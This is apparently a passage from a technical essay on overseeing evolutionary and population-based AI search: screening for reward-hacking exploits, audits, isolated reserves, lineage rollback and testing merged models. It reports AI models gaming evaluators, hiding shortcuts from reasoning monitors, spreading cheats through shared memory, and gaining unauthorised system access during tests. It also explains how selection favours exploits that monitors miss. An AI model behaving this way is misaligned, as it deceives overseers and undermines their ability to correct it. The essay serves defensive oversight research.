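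The 95% chance of a failure assumes that the screen misses each exploit independently. If all 29 exploits use the same trick, and there is a 10% chance that the screen does not recognise it, then either all 29 pass or none does. The chance of a failure drops to 10%, but the average number missed is still 2.9. Descendants of a missed exploit would also keep passing, because the screen would fail to recognise the trick at every crossing.

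Shared blind spots also weaken a second screen. If two screens each miss 10% of exploits and their misses are independent, only 1% of exploits pass both, which gives the 25% chance in the table. If 5% of exploits use tricks that neither screen can recognise, and only the other misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the 29 passes both screens rises to 79%. Adding more screens with the same blind spot cannot bring it below 77%. A second screen is therefore most useful if it works differently from the first, for example by running programs on held-out data instead of reading their code.

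A developer also needs to know what share of exploits the screen catches, which Vesper's count of rejected programs does not show. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and language-model judges can both be unreliable, and builds detectable loopholes into coding tasks so that software can identify any agent that uses them. The same method could measure how many exploits a screen misses. A developer would need to test the screen on 299 known exploits, with no misses, to support a catch rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. Even then, the screen might catch a smaller share of the exploits that the search invents.

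Networks are also hard to inspect because nobody can read weights as they read code. Overseers could look for internal activity that corresponds to an unwanted trait. But Soubki and colleagues point out that a network may represent the same trait differently after more training, so a detector that worked on an ancestor may need refitting for its descendants.

### Audit again later

Since any realistic screen will miss something, the overseer should be able to search old members again with better methods. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an example from outside population search, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but left out some transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic later scanned these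 and found a fourth incident.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial filter looked for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts it flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The earlier scan had failed because its coverage was too narrow, and a higher catch rate on the transcripts it did scan would not have fixed that. The wider search was possible because the records still existed.

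An audit of a population also has to lead to removing the members that use an exploit. By the time an overseer recognises the exploit, descendants of the member that first used it may fill several subpopulations.

### When the search adapts to the screen

When a screen decides which members the system may copy, passing that screen becomes part of fitness. Traits that the screen misses therefore have an advantage over those it detects.

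Suppose a population has 100 exploits. The screen catches each of the 95 obvious ones with probability 0.9 and each of the five subtle ones with probability 0.5. After one inspection, an average of 9.5 obvious and 2.5 subtle exploits remain. If the survivors multiply at equal rates, the ratio of subtle to obvious exploits rises fivefold with each inspection. After three inspections, 87% of the remaining exploits are subtle, and the catch rate has fallen from 88% to 55%, although the screen has not changed.

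Screening still helps in this example. If exploits weren't copied between inspections, fewer than one of the 100 would remain after three rounds. But once only subtle exploits are left, each inspection halves their number, so they spread if they more than double between inspections. A rare exploit with an advantage of s = 0.1 doubles in about seven generations, so inspecting the whole population every ten generations would slow its spread but not stop it.

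*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a related effect at Google. In one training run, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), also reports that words related to such shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more common. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports the view that the penalty taught the model to stop mentioning them. But the evidence comes from a single small training run that changed one model's habits, whereas a migration screen selects among members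 of a population.

The problem is likely to be worse if the system adds the screen's result to the score or shows it to the language model, which can then revise a rejected program until it passes. Keeping the result secret prevents this but does not stop the selection in the example.

A better safeguard is a separate audit that never influences which members the system copies. Soubki and colleagues argue that developers should monitor traits outside the reward throughout training. In a population, an overseer could calculate the covariance between the score and the audit's findings in each round. A positive value would indicate that selection favours the unwanted trait, possibly while the trait was still rare. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a method for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. This method might help to separate the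 effect of the evaluator from that of the screen. Both works study reinforcement learning, and neither approach has been tested in populations with migration.

The audit cannot stay completely separate from selection if the developer acts on its results. Restarting a run after a bad result is also a form of selection, though it happens far less often than copying. Using new audit questions after each restart would weaken this selection further.

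### Restrict what may cross

Settings are the easiest to control, because an overseer can limit each number to a safe range and a few numbers cannot store an answer. But in the DeepMind Lab tests of population-based training, copying only settings did worse than random search. Copied settings could also lead a network to relearn the same exploit.

Weights pass on whatever a network has learned, so the one-sided migration rule in MF-PBT, which restricts only settings, offers little protection.

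When the members are programs, the system could move only the editable part of each program and insert it into a clean template on arrival. No one seems to have tested this as a migration rule, but it could have stopped the CacheCraft exploits. Two of them lost their high scores once the researchers restored the missing step. A template cannot remove an exploit in the editable part.

Sharing only information also carries risk. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, a model that seldom cheated when working alone cheated in nearly every case once the shared record contained an accepted cheat. The agents often cited the cheat's acceptance as their reason for copying it, and they were more likely to cheat on a new problem afterwards. A shared record should therefore leave out known exploits or clearly mark them as rejected, though agents could still learn how a marked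 exploit works.

The overseer would also need to screen plans and advice. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, an agent at the sixth step of a chain spread an exploit through shared memory more strongly than the agent that started the chain. The two agents used different language models, which may explain the difference.

Tighter restrictions also block useful exchange. The self-improving agents that shared experience gathered more useful tools in one agent than separate branches did.

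### Keep an isolated reserve

A reserve is a subpopulation that receives no migrants. Overseers can compare it with the main population and, if it stays free of unwanted traits, restart training from its members. Suppose the main population scores 95 on the training evaluator and the reserve scores 90, but on a held-out test the main population scores 80 and the reserve 85. The main population's lead on the training evaluator then probably comes from an exploit or from overfitting to that evaluator.

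A reserve that sends out no members does not dilute exploits in the other subpopulations the way a Bt refuge dilutes resistance. The biological evidence for keeping such a reserve comes instead from isolated populations, such as the bacteria that evolved more varied resistance mutations than mixed populations under the same drug. Those bacteria still became resistant, and a reserve selected on the same score can likewise develop its own exploits.

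In the earlier model with 12 subpopulations, an exploit has a 0.001 chance of arising in each one per generation. One reserve has a 74% chance of staying free of exploits for 300 generations. With three reserves, the chance that at least one stays free of them is 98%, but the reserves take up a quarter of the subpopulations. If exploits are ten times as common, that chance falls to 14%. Reserves therefore protect best against exploits that rarely arise.

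### Record lineages and prepare for rollback

To remove an exploit, the overseer has to know where it has spread. Vesper's database stores each program's ancestry, code changes and score, whereas CodeEvolve deletes the link between a migrant and its parent. A full record would also list each migration and every shared entry that an agent read before writing a program.

With such a record, an overseer could remove an exploit in five steps:

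1. Test saved ancestors to find where the exploit first appeared. If it persisted from then on, repeatedly halving the range finds it among 1,000 ancestors in about ten tests.
2. Stop its descendants in every subpopulation from reproducing.
3. Remove the exploit from shared records.
4. Fix the evaluator and score the remaining members again.
5. Refill the affected subpopulations from saved members that pass the new tests.

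The fourth step matters because the search could otherwise select the same exploit again. No source here reports a test of the whole procedure.

Removing a bad network's descendants can erase most of a run's progress. In two population-based training runs, every final network descended from one initial network. If that ancestor had been bad, removing its descendants would have eliminated the entire final population, so rollback also needs earlier saved versions. Saving only the top scorers is risky because they may be closely related and share the same exploit.

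Saved versions of large networks take up far more space than source code. A model with 7 billion weights needs about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving 32 such models in each of 20 rounds takes about 9 terabytes.

Recombination makes removal harder still. Suppose that 1% of models are bad and each new model merges two random parents from the previous generation. After eight generations, about 92% of models have at least one bad ancestor, although many will have inherited very little from it. Removing all of these models would destroy nearly the whole population. It is more practical to use ancestry to decide which models to test first, and to remove those that fail.

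### Test merged models afresh

A merged model can lack a safety skill that one of its parents had. The Gemma merges, for example, still refused attacks but could no longer rate harm. The overseer therefore has to test each important behaviour separately in each new merge.

Testing 1,000 merges on 1,000 safety prompts each would take a million answers. Cheng and colleagues suggest speeding up ordinary scoring by starting with quick, rough tests and saving slower, more accurate ones for later. The same approach would shorten safety testing. If every merge were tested on 50 prompts, and only the 50 models about to migrate were tested on the full 1,000, the total would be 100,000 answers. The short test would miss some rare failures, but the full test could catch them before migration.

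Another option is to include safety examples in the data that guides the merge, which worked well in experiments by Hammoud and colleagues. The search then selects partly for performance on those examples, so the final test should use different ones.

### The cost to the search

Inspection uses computing that could otherwise produce new candidates. With Vesper's stronger programming model and no shared database, the same token budget produced an average of 452 programs without inspection and 338 with it. The best valid score was the same in both cases. With the weaker model, inspection found no exploits, and the best score was 2.62721 with inspection and 2.63586 without it. Each condition had only two runs, so this difference may be due to chance. Still, inspection is a poor use of the budget if exploits are very rare and cause little harm.

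Strict entry tests can also reject good members when scores are noisy. On a network-control task whose scores varied from run to run, one of the systems tested by Cheng and colleagues rejected 89% to 97% of proposed programs after comparing them on small samples. They recommend using the median of several evaluations, which takes more computing but makes rejection depend less on chance.

Hiding the evaluator has a drawback too, because detailed feedback helps the language model improve its programs. In a scheduling task, showing only the total cost led to savings of 7.7%, while showing the five worst cases led to 13.0%. Showing full details of every case led to only 10.2%, which the researchers attribute to overfitting. They did not measure how often each level of feedback led to exploits.

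Keeping subpopulations different can help both oversight and search. On a table-reordering task, Cheng and colleagues found that scores never exceeded 0.74 when every island began with the same program, but one island reached 0.7755 when the starting programs varied.

Rejected programs may also contain useful ideas. In the same task, one program failed because it ran past the 600-second limit. A repaired version took 2.6 seconds and became the best program of the run. An overseer could repair some programs that use exploits in the same way, by removing the exploit, scoring the program again and letting it reproduce only if it still did well.
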